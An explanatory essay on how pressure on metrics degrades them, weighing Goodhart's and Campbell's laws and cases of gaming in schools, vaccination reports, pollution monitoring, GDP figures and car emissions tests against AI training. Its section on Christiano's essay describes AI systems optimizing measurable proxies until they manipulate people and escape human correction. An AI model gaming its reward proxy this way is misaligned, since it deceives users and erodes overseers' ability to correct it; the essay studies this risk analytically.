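# Comparing optimization pressure on social metrics and in AI training

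## Why it matters how hard a metric was pushed

People often can't directly measure what they want, so they reward something related that they can count. A school that wants its pupils to learn, for example, rewards exam marks. Learning is the goal, and exam marks are the proxy, which in public life is usually called a metric. A proxy that tracks its goal well can stop doing so once people have a reason to raise it. AI developers face the same problem, because they train chatbots to raise a score that stands in for what users want. Some researchers fear that increasingly capable systems trained this way will lead society astray. Others answer that many social metrics kept working after they became targets. The strength of that answer depends on how hard people pushed to raise those metrics, which is difficult to judge without a way to measure that pressure.

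*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a hypothetical teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, then announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Learning is the goal and the number of questions is the proxy. Before the announcement, the number was a fair sign of learning. Afterwards, a student can raise it by asking questions that waste the class's time. This is gaming, which means raising the proxy by actions that do not serve the goal. If the gap between questions and learning keeps growing, that is drift. How far it grows presumably depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard people or machines push a proxy. Here the pressure is greater if questions count for half the grade rather than two per cent, or if the rule lasts a year rather than a week.

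### Goodhart and Campbell

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the best-known statement of the problem at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He was referring to the relation between the quantity of money in an economy and incomes, and so inflation. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by this relation, and each chose the measure of money for which it had been the steadiest. By 1975, as Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), many of these relations had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain part of that, but he was struck that the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

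He describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. Another reason for caution is that a bank that picks whichever measure has looked steadiest will tend to pick one that was steady partly by luck, which is unlikely to last. Some of the extra breakdown would therefore have happened even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell described the problem slightly before Goodhart, presenting a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim thinks Goodhart found it independently. Campbell's law says that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the number will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. His evidence, which he admitted was mostly anecdotal, included a comparison from Chicago.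 The city had elaborate precautions to protect its vote counts and very few to protect its census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the votes. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had long tried to corrupt them, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

Under Campbell's law, corruption increases with use. Goodhart's law instead describes what happens "once pressure is placed" on a measure, and Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase, now the most quoted version, keeps only this on-or-off condition: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is refuted by a single target that stayed a good measure. Campbell's law is not, because it implies that light use causes little corruption. Anyone who offers a successful metric as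 a counterexample should say which of these claims it is meant to refute.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Pressure on a metric can make it less reliable through several processes, which do not all require the same amount of pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of these processes.

Regressional failure comes from noise and affects every imperfect proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing whatever scores highest on the proxy selects for lucky errors as well as for the goal. For instance, height goes with skill at basketball, but the tallest people alive are unlikely to be the best players. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with equal variance. The expected value of the goal is then half the proxy score. At a proxy score of 2, the goal averages 1 and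 the gap between them is 1. At a score of 6, the goal averages 3 and the gap is 3. Harder selection widens the gap, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising, at least under these assumptions about the noise.

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the proxy and goal moving together. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. Its readings track storm damage in ordinary weather but stop doing so in stronger winds. A proxy can fail like this because its formula was a rough fit, good in the middle of the data and bad at the edges, or because the world works differently outside the observed range. Either way, a proxy that works under mild selection may fail without warning under strong selection.

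In causal failure, the person in charge breaks the link between the metric and the goal by acting on the system. For example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many in one area that they slow the wind the model described. In such cases, more extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones. But some causal failures take little effort, as when a teacher makes marks meaningless by simply writing in higher ones.

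Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own aims. The University of Bonn (2023) recounts how the French government of colonial Hanoi paid citizens for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, presumably left alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms.

Manheim and Garrabrant treat selection pressure as a condition of both regressional and extremal failure, and they hold that all Goodhart effects matter more as the proxy is optimized more strongly. But in one of their models of adversarial failure, the agent needs only weak selection to hijack the regulator's choice, provided it knows which metric the regulator will use. Weak pressure is therefore a good explanation of why a metric never reached extremal failure. It explains much less when people had easy ways to game the metric and any reason to use them, so a metric that survived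 under those conditions is more interesting.

### Christiano's gradual failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known statement of the fear about AI that these metrics might be evidence against. In the first part, he argues that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could itself become a slow catastrophe. He thinks the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise, is probably wrong.

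The argument starts from the limits of trial and error. Suppose you want to convince Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many ways of persuading him and keep what works, or build a model that predicts what he will do. But suppose you want to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants. Trial and error doesn't help, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. You have to understand what you are doing and why it will turn out well. Goals that people can measure over short periods are already easier to pursue than goals they can't, and machine learning widens the difference because it can try huge numbers of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions.

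From there Christiano expects powerful optimization of easily measured goals to take over from human intentions in setting society's course. Companies serve customers as measured by profit, and eventually this comes to mean manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces drive down complaints while the public's sense of security becomes false. Investors who want to do some good end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have. For a while people notice such problems and patch them with better proxies and new restrictions, until the patching too becomes more than human reasoning can manage. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. (The essay's second part, about systems that seek influence for themselves and then break down suddenly, is a separate worry.)

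This forecast rests on an argument rather than an empirical finding, and it has critics. The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes much of it in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objects that research on people who hire agents has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome. In Christiano's account, proxies work for some time before they stop tracking what they stand for, so a metric that works under today's pressure is consistent with it.

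### The counterexample and the reply

The argument from history is roughly that a government or a profession made some metric a target, people responded, and both the metric and the thing it stood for rose. The conclusion is that targeting a proxy does not have to ruin it, and that there is less reason to expect AI systems trained on proxies to lead society to outcomes it never wanted.

The third step is the hard one because a metric can't be used to check itself. It requires an audit measure, a second measure of the goal that nobody gains anything by raising. Campbell describes a teaching scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test, which the scores alone could not show. As with regressional failure, selecting on one measure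 also selects for that measure's errors, so a second measure is useful to the extent that its errors are different. Scores on two tests that both reward exam technique would rise together, which would be little evidence that pupils had learned more.

An audit measure can also become unreliable once someone's pay or position depends on it. *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell, 1991), written in 1971, mentions a proposal for independent agencies to collect the data on social experiments, and discusses surveys that would let welfare recipients judge the services they receive. Campbell points out that the safeguards around voting developed because votes mattered to governments, and he expected the surveys to face the same kinds of problems as voting once they mattered too.

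A surviving metric is one that people targeted and that, according to an audit measure, kept tracking its goal. People who share Christiano's worry can answer any such case by saying that nobody pushed the metric very hard. This reply is fair because it follows from Campbell's law, which is about degree, and from the nature of extremal failure. It also fits Christiano's own story, in which proxies hold up early on. If AI will apply far more pressure than any school board or health ministry ever did, we may learn little about AI from a metric that survived pressure from a school board.

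It is hard to know that the pressure was weak. Suppose two cities pay head teachers the same bonus for higher reading scores. In one city an independent reading test rises along with the scores, and in the other it stays flat. Someone who judges pressure by results will conclude that the second city pushed harder, although the bonuses were identical. By that method, every proxy that fails was under strong pressure and every proxy that holds up was under weak pressure. "Strong pressure ruins proxies" then becomes true by definition, and no evidence from schools, hospitals or central banks could count against it. It also could not support a forecast about AI, because nobody could tell how much pressure an AI system was applying until after the damage.

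The reply is informative only if pressure can be measured independently of whether the metric survived or failed. If such a measure shows that the two cities pushed equally hard, something else must explain their different results, perhaps a better test or stricter exam supervision. Goodhart and Campbell both had a crude measure of this kind, because they could tell whether a metric had been targeted. Before the relation broke down, it was already on record which kind of money a central bank had targeted. It was also already on record that votes determined who got jobs and the census did not. But knowing whether a metric was targeted doesn't tell us how hard it was pushed, which is what the reply is about.

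Four inputs make up the push on a proxy, and an observer can in principle record each of them without knowing how the story ended:

- Stakes: what a person or organization gains or loses when the number moves.
- Number of optimizing agents: how many people, firms or programs are looking for ways to raise it.
- Capacity to game: how easily they could raise it without serving the goal, given the rules, who collects the data and how skilled they are.
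- Duration: how long they have had to learn.

Capacity to game is the easiest of these to get wrong. If the only sign that a metric was hard to game is that nobody gamed it, the argument is circular again. The judgement has to rest on facts such as who marks the tests and whether anyone checks.

The inputs still don't measure how people responded. In the classroom, the share of the grade that depends on questions is an input, and the resulting change from, say, five questions a lesson to forty is the movement in behaviour. Shy students might barely react even to a large reward, while a small one might be enough for keen students to transform the lesson. Measuring movement requires a baseline of what the class would have done without the rule, since a livelier topic could also have raised the count. In AI training, researchers can measure movement with a statistic called KL divergence, which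 compares a system's behaviour before and after the push. For social metrics, the baseline is usually much harder to establish. A large movement is not necessarily drift, because the forty questions might all be good ones, and the audit measure is needed to check whether they are.

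## Stakes and the number of people pursuing a metric

The stakes of a metric are how much someone's payoff changes for each unit the metric moves. If a school offers its teachers £50 for every extra pupil who passes an exam, a teacher's stakes are £50 per pass. Stakes depend on the person and the rule that applies to them, so the same pass might be worth a university place to the pupil and nothing to the examiner.

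Payoffs can be money, jobs or reputation, which are hard to add together. Money is the easiest to record. *Rotten Apples*, by Jacob and Levitt, mentions that California offered bonuses of up to $25,000 per teacher in schools whose test scores rose a lot. Losing a job is all or nothing and usually unlikely, so the stakes depend on how much one more point changes the chance of losing it. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that whole school staffs in some states had to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results. Reputation has no obvious price, although people clearly work hard to protect it.

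### Rewards at a threshold

Many rules reward people for reaching a threshold rather than for each point gained. In 1996 Chicago's public school system began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school where half the pupils reach the norm gains nothing under this rule if one more pupil does. For a school near the threshold, whether one more pupil makes a difference depends on luck.

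Suppose luck moves a school's share up or down each year along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A school that expects a share of 15 per cent has a 50 per cent risk of probation. Raising its expected share by one point cuts the risk to about 37 per cent, so the point is worth 13 per cent of the value the school places on avoiding probation. For a school that expects 21 per cent, an extra point cuts the risk from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent, so it is worth about a tenth as much. In general, if the school values avoiding probation at B, luck has standard deviation σ and the school expects to land a distance d from the line, the stakes per point are (B/σ) × φ(d/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A smaller σ concentrates the pressure more tightly around the line.

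The average pressure across all schools can therefore look mild while a few schools are under great pressure. Pressure is also uneven within a classroom, since a teacher who wants more pupils above the norm gains most by raising the scores of those just below it. In an earlier version of their study, Jacob and Levitt found that teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally the year before.

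### What happened when the stakes rose

Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers or administrators who cheated on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, for instance by changing pupils' answers. They used the answers of Chicago pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000, which covered more than 40,000 classroom-years. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and barely rose, or fell, the next. They also searched for suspicious answers, such as an identical run of correct answers to hard questions from many weak pupils. Either sign can appear by chance, but in honest classrooms the two are only weakly related. Jacob and Levitt estimated how often both would appear without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms cheated each year.

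In spring 2002 the city let researchers retest more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, as an audit, a few weeks after the real exam. The classes the researchers thought most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain shrank to 12.6. Classes with large gains and normal answer patterns had gained 20.6 points, and their gain on the retest was 21.1.

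Before 1996 the scores had mostly told teachers and parents how a child was getting on. That changed with probation and a new rule requiring pupils in grades three, six and eight to reach minimum scores to move up a grade. Across all classrooms, neither policy was associated with a statistically significant increase in cheating. But in classes one standard deviation below average on earlier scores, one policy raised the rate of cheating by about 0.43 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, from a baseline of 1.1 per cent on any one subject test. (Jacob and Levitt's text attributes the larger increase to the promotion rule, but their table attributes it to probation.) Classes well above average showed no significant change. A threshold should produce roughly this difference between weaker and stronger classes.

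These are large proportional increases for stakes that look modest. No elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years, and the promotion rule affected pupils rather than teachers' pay. Yet Jacob and Levitt gathered from talking to teachers and administrators that both groups saw probation as extremely undesirable. Counting only lost jobs would put the stakes at zero, which evidently understates how teachers saw them.

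The study's main weakness is that its method catches only blatant cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested the method by altering answer sheets themselves. They detected fewer than 60 per cent of cases when they changed six answers for half of a class, and 4 per cent when they changed three answers for a quarter of a class. The method would therefore have missed most teachers who responded to the new rules more subtly. The two policies also began within about a year of each other, so the study can compare weaker stakes with stronger ones but can't show how cheating grows as the stakes rise gradually.

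### Paying by the unit

Stakes are easier to quantify when a funder pays a fixed price. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, ran a programme that first invested in a country's immunization services. By Gavi's account, it then paid the country $20 for each additional child who got three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). Gavi relied on the countries' own counts of these children. There was no threshold, so a country received the same $20 for every additional child it reported.

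Household surveys offer a check on governments' reports, because governments earned nothing from high survey results. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, a summary by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation of research published in 2008, compares the surveys with the reports. Countries in the programme reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million, a little over half as many. Gavi paid out $290 million, but the survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

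This doesn't show that the $20 caused the exaggeration. Clinics in poor countries may keep bad records whether or not anyone pays for them. A comment published by the Center for Global Development pointed out that the researchers had tested only one explanation for the gap, a Gavi agreement.

Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, came closer to isolating the effect of the payment by comparing DTP3 with measles vaccination, which didn't earn it. Using 91 surveys from 41 African countries, they measured how much faster official DTP3 figures rose after 2000 than survey figures did, then subtracted the same difference for measles. Their slides put the DTP3 discrepancy at 4.6 per cent, which was 2.3 more than for measles, so about half of it also appeared for a vaccine that earned no payment. When they looked at yearly changes instead of levels, the DTP3 discrepancy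 grew 4.5 per cent a year faster than the one for measles. A Center for Global Development blog post on the research, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, gives the overall effect as a 5 per cent overestimate of coverage. The slides give no standard errors for the vaccination estimates, so it is hard to tell how reliable these numbers are.

*Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017) provides evidence on the other side. It matched 71 surveys to official figures for children born around 2009 to 2013. Official coverage was typically 27 percentage points above survey coverage for DTP3 and 26 to 30 points above it for the other vaccines. DTP3 didn't stand out among countries eligible for Gavi money either. This doesn't directly contradict Sandefur and Glassman, because they compared changes around the time the payments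 began, while Dolan and MacNeil compared levels years later. Staff who exaggerate one vaccine's numbers may also exaggerate the rest, which would hide the effect of the payment. An effect of a few points would also be hard to see against a gap of 27. The payment probably made the exaggeration somewhat worse, but most of it seems to have had other causes.

### Rating the pressure in American states

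Both of these cases compare strong stakes with weaker stakes or none. Testing whether damage increases with the stakes requires a scale of how strong the stakes are. Before the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every state to test its pupils and intervene in weak schools, states chose their own rules. Some states' rules were much tougher than others, and researchers have tried to rank them.

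Loeb and Carnoy (2004), in *Does external accountability affect student outcomes?*, scored each of the 50 states from zero to five on its use of high-stakes tests to punish and reward schools. They compared the scores with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that carried no rewards or penalties for individual schools. Between 1996 and 2000, eighth-graders in high-scoring states improved significantly more in mathematics. Loveless (2005) reports that a state two steps higher on the scale gained about half a standard deviation more, after controls for school revenue, enrolment and the share of Black and Hispanic pupils. (This is presumably the standard deviation of gains across states, since the effect would be enormous if it referred to individual pupils.) According to Dee and Jacob (2009), the relationship was particularly strong for Black and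 Hispanic eighth-graders. States could have raised their averages by holding weak pupils back or letting them drop out, but Loeb and Carnoy found neither significantly more pupils repeating a grade nor lower rates of high school completion in high-scoring states.

NAEP is the audit measure, so its rise in the states with higher stakes shows that pupils there learned more mathematics. This seems to count against the view that higher stakes always ruin a metric. But it doesn't show whether drift was larger in those states, because that depends on whether scores on the states' own tests rose even faster. Those states may also have been improving their schools in other ways at the same time.

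For *High-Stakes Testing and Student Achievement*, Nichols, Glass and Berliner (2006) compiled a portfolio of documents on each of 25 states, covering how the state had introduced accountability and with what impact. Dorn, the journal's editor, explains that they pooled many reviewers' ratings of the pressure in each state and used one expert's ratings to follow pressure over time. Reviewers can notice threats and publicity that a list of rules leaves out. In *The failure of educational accountability to work as intended*, Nichols summarizes the group's studies as linking pressure to achievement in fourth-grade mathematics, less strongly in eighth-grade mathematics, and not at all in reading.

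The weakness of this method is that a rating of "impact" can include how people reacted to the pressure. A reviewer who reads about schools reacting frantically, for example, will probably rate the pressure as high. If the rating partly reflects people's reactions, it can't independently explain them, and the argument about strong pressure is still partly circular.

*Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* used another index, which scored how strict each state's rules were under the 2001 law, based on details such as how hard it was for a pupil to count as proficient and whether retests were allowed. The index's links to NAEP results were inconsistent across grades and subjects, perhaps because strictness is different from stakes. A very demanding standard puts some schools close to the passing line and others so far below it that an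 extra point hardly changes their chances of passing.

### How many people are trying

More people pursuing a metric can increase the pressure on it in several ways, and you can't tell from a head count alone which ones apply.

The more people independently pursue a metric, the more likely it is that one of them finds a trick. Suppose each school has a one in 1,000 chance each year of discovering a way to raise scores without teaching anything. The chance that at least one school discovers it that year is about 1 per cent among ten schools and 63 per cent among 1,000. Something similar happens in AI training, where a system can make many attempts in parallel. More attempts also raise the best result, though only slowly. But if the school that finds the trick keeps it secret, the average score across the city barely changes.

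The average changes much more if other schools copy the trick. The damage therefore depends on how easily methods spread between schools, and ten schools that share a consultant may do more of it than 1,000 that never talk. In Chicago, cheating clustered within schools. When the share of a school's other classes that cheated on a subject was ten percentage points higher, a class was about 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to cheat on that subject, against the baseline of 1.1 per cent. Cheating in a school's other classes in earlier years also predicted cheating.

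This looks like copying, but Jacob and Levitt note that a principal, counsellor or test coordinator could instead have been altering the answer sheets for several classes, in which case one person would account for six cheating classrooms. Teachers in the same school also face the same threat of probation, so some of them could have started cheating independently.

The agents can be just as hard to identify when a government reports a false number. Sandefur and Glassman think that governments misled donors in the vaccination case, while in primary education schools misled their own governments. When African countries abolished school fees and began to pay schools a grant per pupil, each extra name on the register brought the school more money. In data from 21 countries, official enrolment had been growing only slightly faster than surveys suggested. After the change, the discrepancy grew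 by roughly 10 percentage points. In Kenya between 1998 and 2003, official enrolment rose from 56 to 74 per cent, while surveys showed a slight fall, from 82 to 79.

The number of people able to inflate a figure may not explain why the enrolment numbers went further wrong than the vaccination figures. Many schools could inflate their registers, whereas a few officials in each health ministry could inflate vaccination figures, but the stakes also differed, and schools may have struggled to count the new pupils that free schooling brought in. The vaccination figures also may not have gone wrong in the ministries. Dolan and MacNeil suggest that staff who record the doses might be inclined to over-report them, in which case thousands of people could have inflated the figures.

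Competition can spread gaming even if nobody already in the field changes how they work. Suppose one academic researcher in ten splits every study into two papers, and every few years universities dismiss the half of researchers with the fewest papers. If none of the splitters is in that half, they make up a fifth of those who remain. If the survivors then train newcomers to work as they do, splitters become a fifth of the whole field. After a second round they are two-fifths, and after a third they are four-fifths.

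You could not tell from publication counts alone that this had happened. Papers per researcher might rise because of competition, but also because teams grew, funding increased or software made the work faster. To separate these explanations, you would have to know who left the field, and whether they had published less because they did less research or because they chose not to split it into more papers.

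This kind of selection happens only when participants compete. Chicago's schools weren't competing, because any number of them could clear the 15 per cent line. Nor were the countries Gavi funded, because the amount it paid per child didn't fall when other countries reported more children. A school that refused to cheat might still have ended up on probation, but cheating by other schools didn't make that more likely.

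### What to record

A defensible score for stakes should be based on the rule and assigned by someone who doesn't know how the metric turned out. For money, the score would record the payment per unit as a share of the agent's income or budget, since $20 per child matters more to a ministry that spends very little. For a threshold, it would record the size of the reward or penalty and how many people are close enough for an extra point to matter. Penalties need two entries, one for what the authorities threatened and one for how often they carried it out. In Chicago's elementary schools, the first entry would be dismissal or reassignment of the whole staff, and the second would be never. Reputation needs its own entry, perhaps just a note of who sees the results and whether the label is public. Combining the entries into a single figure would require deciding how much money is equivalent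 to a given amount of humiliation, so they should stay separate, and one case should rank above another only when it is higher on most of them.

The score should count as agents the people who can change the metric and who gain if it rises. It should also record how many of them decide independently, how easily a trick spreads among them, and what share of those with low numbers lose their place each year. Jacob and Levitt's data cover about 5,000 classrooms a year, which is a reasonable count of agents if teachers changed the answers. If test coordinators changed them, the count should be the number of schools, which is much smaller. When the evidence doesn't show who was responsible, the score should include both counts.

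## Room to game a metric and time to learn how

Even a very large reward won't lead to gaming if the only way to raise the metric is to serve the goal. Capacity to game is the set of actions that raise a metric without serving the goal, together with people's ability to find and hide those actions. A teacher who marks her own pupils' exams can add a few marks to a weak essay, and probably nobody will notice. She can't do this if a stranger marks the essay, however much she wants her pupils to pass. Her capacity to game is then smaller, but she can still drill her pupils on last year's questions.

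The cost of each of these actions includes the effort and the risk of getting caught. Suppose a school pays a teacher £50 for each extra pass, and she could gain one by altering an answer sheet. If she runs a 10 per cent risk of a £2,000 penalty, the expected cost is £200, so cheating isn't worthwhile at £50 or even £150 a pass, but it is at £250. In general, someone who cares only about payoffs will take an action that raises the metric by m units at cost c if s × m > c, where s is the stakes per unit. Raising the stakes can therefore have no effect over a wide range and then quite suddenly have a large one. If cheating takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk, even small stakes are enough.

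### Changing who produces the number

The best evidence on the capacity to game a metric comes from places where somebody changed who produced the metric but left the rewards roughly the same. One example is New York's high schools, where students have to pass a set of exams called the Regents to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, and in the 2000s the cutoffs at 55 and 65 decided which diploma a student could get. Teachers marked the exams of students at their own school.

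Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, counted how many New York City students got each score. In honest results this number should change smoothly from one score to the next, but too few students scored just below the cutoffs and too many at or just above them. To estimate how many scores teachers had inflated, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the cutoffs and used it to predict how many students should have scored near them. They then averaged the shortfall below each cutoff and the surplus above it.

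Between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated about 44 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6 per cent of all exams in the core subjects. The practice was common almost everywhere. Even at a school at the 10th percentile for inflation, teachers raised about 24 per cent of marginal scores. The blatant cheating that Jacob and Levitt found in Chicago, which involved altering multiple-choice answers, was much rarer.

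Until 2011, state rules required schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64. This was meant to check the marking, but it also showed teachers which students were about to fail narrowly. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers just below the cutoffs, and score inflation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 teachers from other schools began to mark the papers at a few central sites, and the inflation disappeared.

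The stakes did not fall during these years. If anything, a score of 65 came to matter more, because the state was phasing out the lower diploma for most students. The reforms therefore come close to testing the effect of capacity alone. Teachers still marked their own school's papers after the first reform, so the 80 per cent drop suggests that most of their capacity had come from re-marking papers they knew were a mark or two short.

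Teachers also inflated scores less when it was harder to do. On the English exam, one extra essay mark usually added four points to the final score, so a paper at 61 to 64 needed one more mark to reach 65, but a paper at 60 needed two. The pattern of scores suggests that teachers were much less willing to raise a 60. The June 2001 chemistry exam was entirely multiple choice and showed significantly less inflation than similar exams, though still some.

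New York City's pupils in grades three to eight also took maths and English tests with important cutoffs, but the state marked these centrally. Dee and colleagues found no jump in those scores at the cutoffs. High stakes alone evidently did not produce inflated marks when teachers couldn't get at the papers. (This doesn't rule out other kinds of gaming. A teacher who drills a whole class on likely questions raises scores across the board and leaves no pile-up at the cutoff.)

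The evidence on motives makes the pressure on a metric harder to score. School ratings, performance pay and graduation rules did not explain how much teachers inflated scores, and the researchers think many teachers were trying to help students avoid the consequences of failing. Someone who recorded only the teachers' own rewards would have judged the pressure to be weak. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics.

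China made a similar change to its air-pollution figures. Cities used to report their own pollution, and the central government suspected local tampering, so it introduced monitors that measured and reported automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution before and after automation, which happened on different days in different cities. Changing the monitors doesn't make the air dirtier, so a jump in reported pollution on that day probably comes from the reporting. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (dust and soot fine enough to inhale) rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

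ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a discussant's slides on a more recent study, puts a national plan with pollution targets in the same years as the arrival of the automatic monitors. The tougher targets probably gave officials more reason to report clean air, yet the reported figures got worse.

Some of the jump could come from the new instruments themselves, which may be more sensitive or placed where the air is dirtier. But Greenstone and colleagues also found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with higher actual pollution. Officials in the most polluted cities had the most reason to under-report, so tampering would explain this pattern more easily than new instruments would.

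Officials can also regain the ability to game a metric. According to ABFER, the more recent study reports that a later reform led to collusive ties with the monitors, and that under-reporting followed. This account is second-hand but plausible, because an official who can't alter a reading may still be able to influence the people who run the equipment.

### Governments that report their own growth

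National income figures are harder to keep out of the control of those who benefit from them, because a government usually compiles its own. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) checked these figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and a government can't easily alter what a satellite records. Martinez examined how much reported GDP (the total output of an economy) rises for a given increase in light, and whether that amount depends on how democratic a country is.

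In data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the same growth in night-time light went with faster reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the research, estimates that autocracies overstate growth by about 35 per cent, so an autocracy whose economy really grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent.

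Autocrats probably have more capacity to exaggerate, since they face fewer opposition politicians, journalists and independent statisticians who could expose a false figure. They may also have different stakes, so a simple comparison with democracies can't separate the effect of capacity from the effect of stakes. It is more informative that the gap between autocracies and democracies was larger when the incentive to exaggerate was stronger, and also when the constraints on exaggeration were weaker. An earlier draft, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), says the incentive was stronger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Aid eligibility may matter because a government that receives aid for being poor has a reason not to look too rich.

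The main dispute about the method is whether the same increase in light reflects the same GDP growth in every country. Growth in banking can raise GDP with little extra light, and electrifying villages adds light even if GDP barely grows. If autocracies really do produce more GDP for each extra unit of light, they will appear to overstate their growth even when their figures are accurate. Martinez tested whether differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization or electrification could explain the result, and concluded that they could not.

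Such tests can account only for differences that somebody has measured. The timing is better evidence, because countries don't change their industries whenever an election approaches. It isn't decisive, though, since governments often spend more before elections, which might raise real output without adding much light. The 35 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that democracies report honestly, so it would be too low if they exaggerate too. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate more is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage, and an average across countries can't show which governments are lying.

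### Rounds of learning

Teachers marking their own school's papers needed no practice to add a mark. Many other ways of gaming take time to discover, so a metric that is reliable in its first year may not be by its tenth. Duration here means the number of rounds in which people have tried something, seen how it affected the metric and had a chance to copy what worked.

Calendar years alone can be misleading because rounds vary so much in length. Suppose 2 per cent of the people pursuing a metric use some trick, and the number doubles after each round as others copy them. After five rounds, 64 per cent are using it. That takes five weeks for sales teams who see a league table every Friday and five years for schools that see exam results every summer.

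A round also teaches people little if luck hides the effect of what they tried. For example, the share of a school's pupils reaching the national norm might vary by luck from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, while a trick adds 1 point. The school would need about 72 years with the trick and 72 without it before the difference was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from luck. If 144 similar schools pooled their results and half of them used the trick, they would reach that threshold after one year. Many people who share what they learn can therefore make up for having little time.

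### The widening gap in European cars

European cars provide one of the best records of a metric diverging from its goal over many years. In 2009 the European Union set limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sold, with fines for exceeding them. The goal was lower emissions on the road, which depend directly on how much fuel a car burns. The proxy was a laboratory test in which a professional driver drove the car through a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill.

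Fuel records from ordinary driving can serve as an audit measure for official emissions figures. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, compiled records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The average official figure for new cars fell from 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, a drop of 30 per cent. But emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by about 8 per cent in 2001 and 39 per cent in 2017. That implies road emissions of about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a drop of only about 10 per cent.

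Carmakers had many ways to improve a test result. Reynaert and Sallee (2019) report in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* that carmakers could submit modified cars for testing. They removed side mirrors and optional equipment, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to the exact series of speeds in the test. The carmakers paid the outside companies that carried out the tests.

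Part of the gap had causes other than gaming. Air conditioning, for instance, became standard in new cars, and it uses fuel on the road but stays off in the laboratory. But Tietge and colleagues cite several studies that conclude most of the gap's increase came from optimizing cars for the test and exploiting loopholes in it.

Reynaert and Sallee tracked more than 250,000 Dutch drivers, mostly of company cars, through the cards they used to pay for fuel. For cars built before 2007, the gap between fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road was small and fairly stable. It then grew quickly, averaging more than 50 per cent by the 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the fuel savings measured in the laboratory since the new policies began were false.

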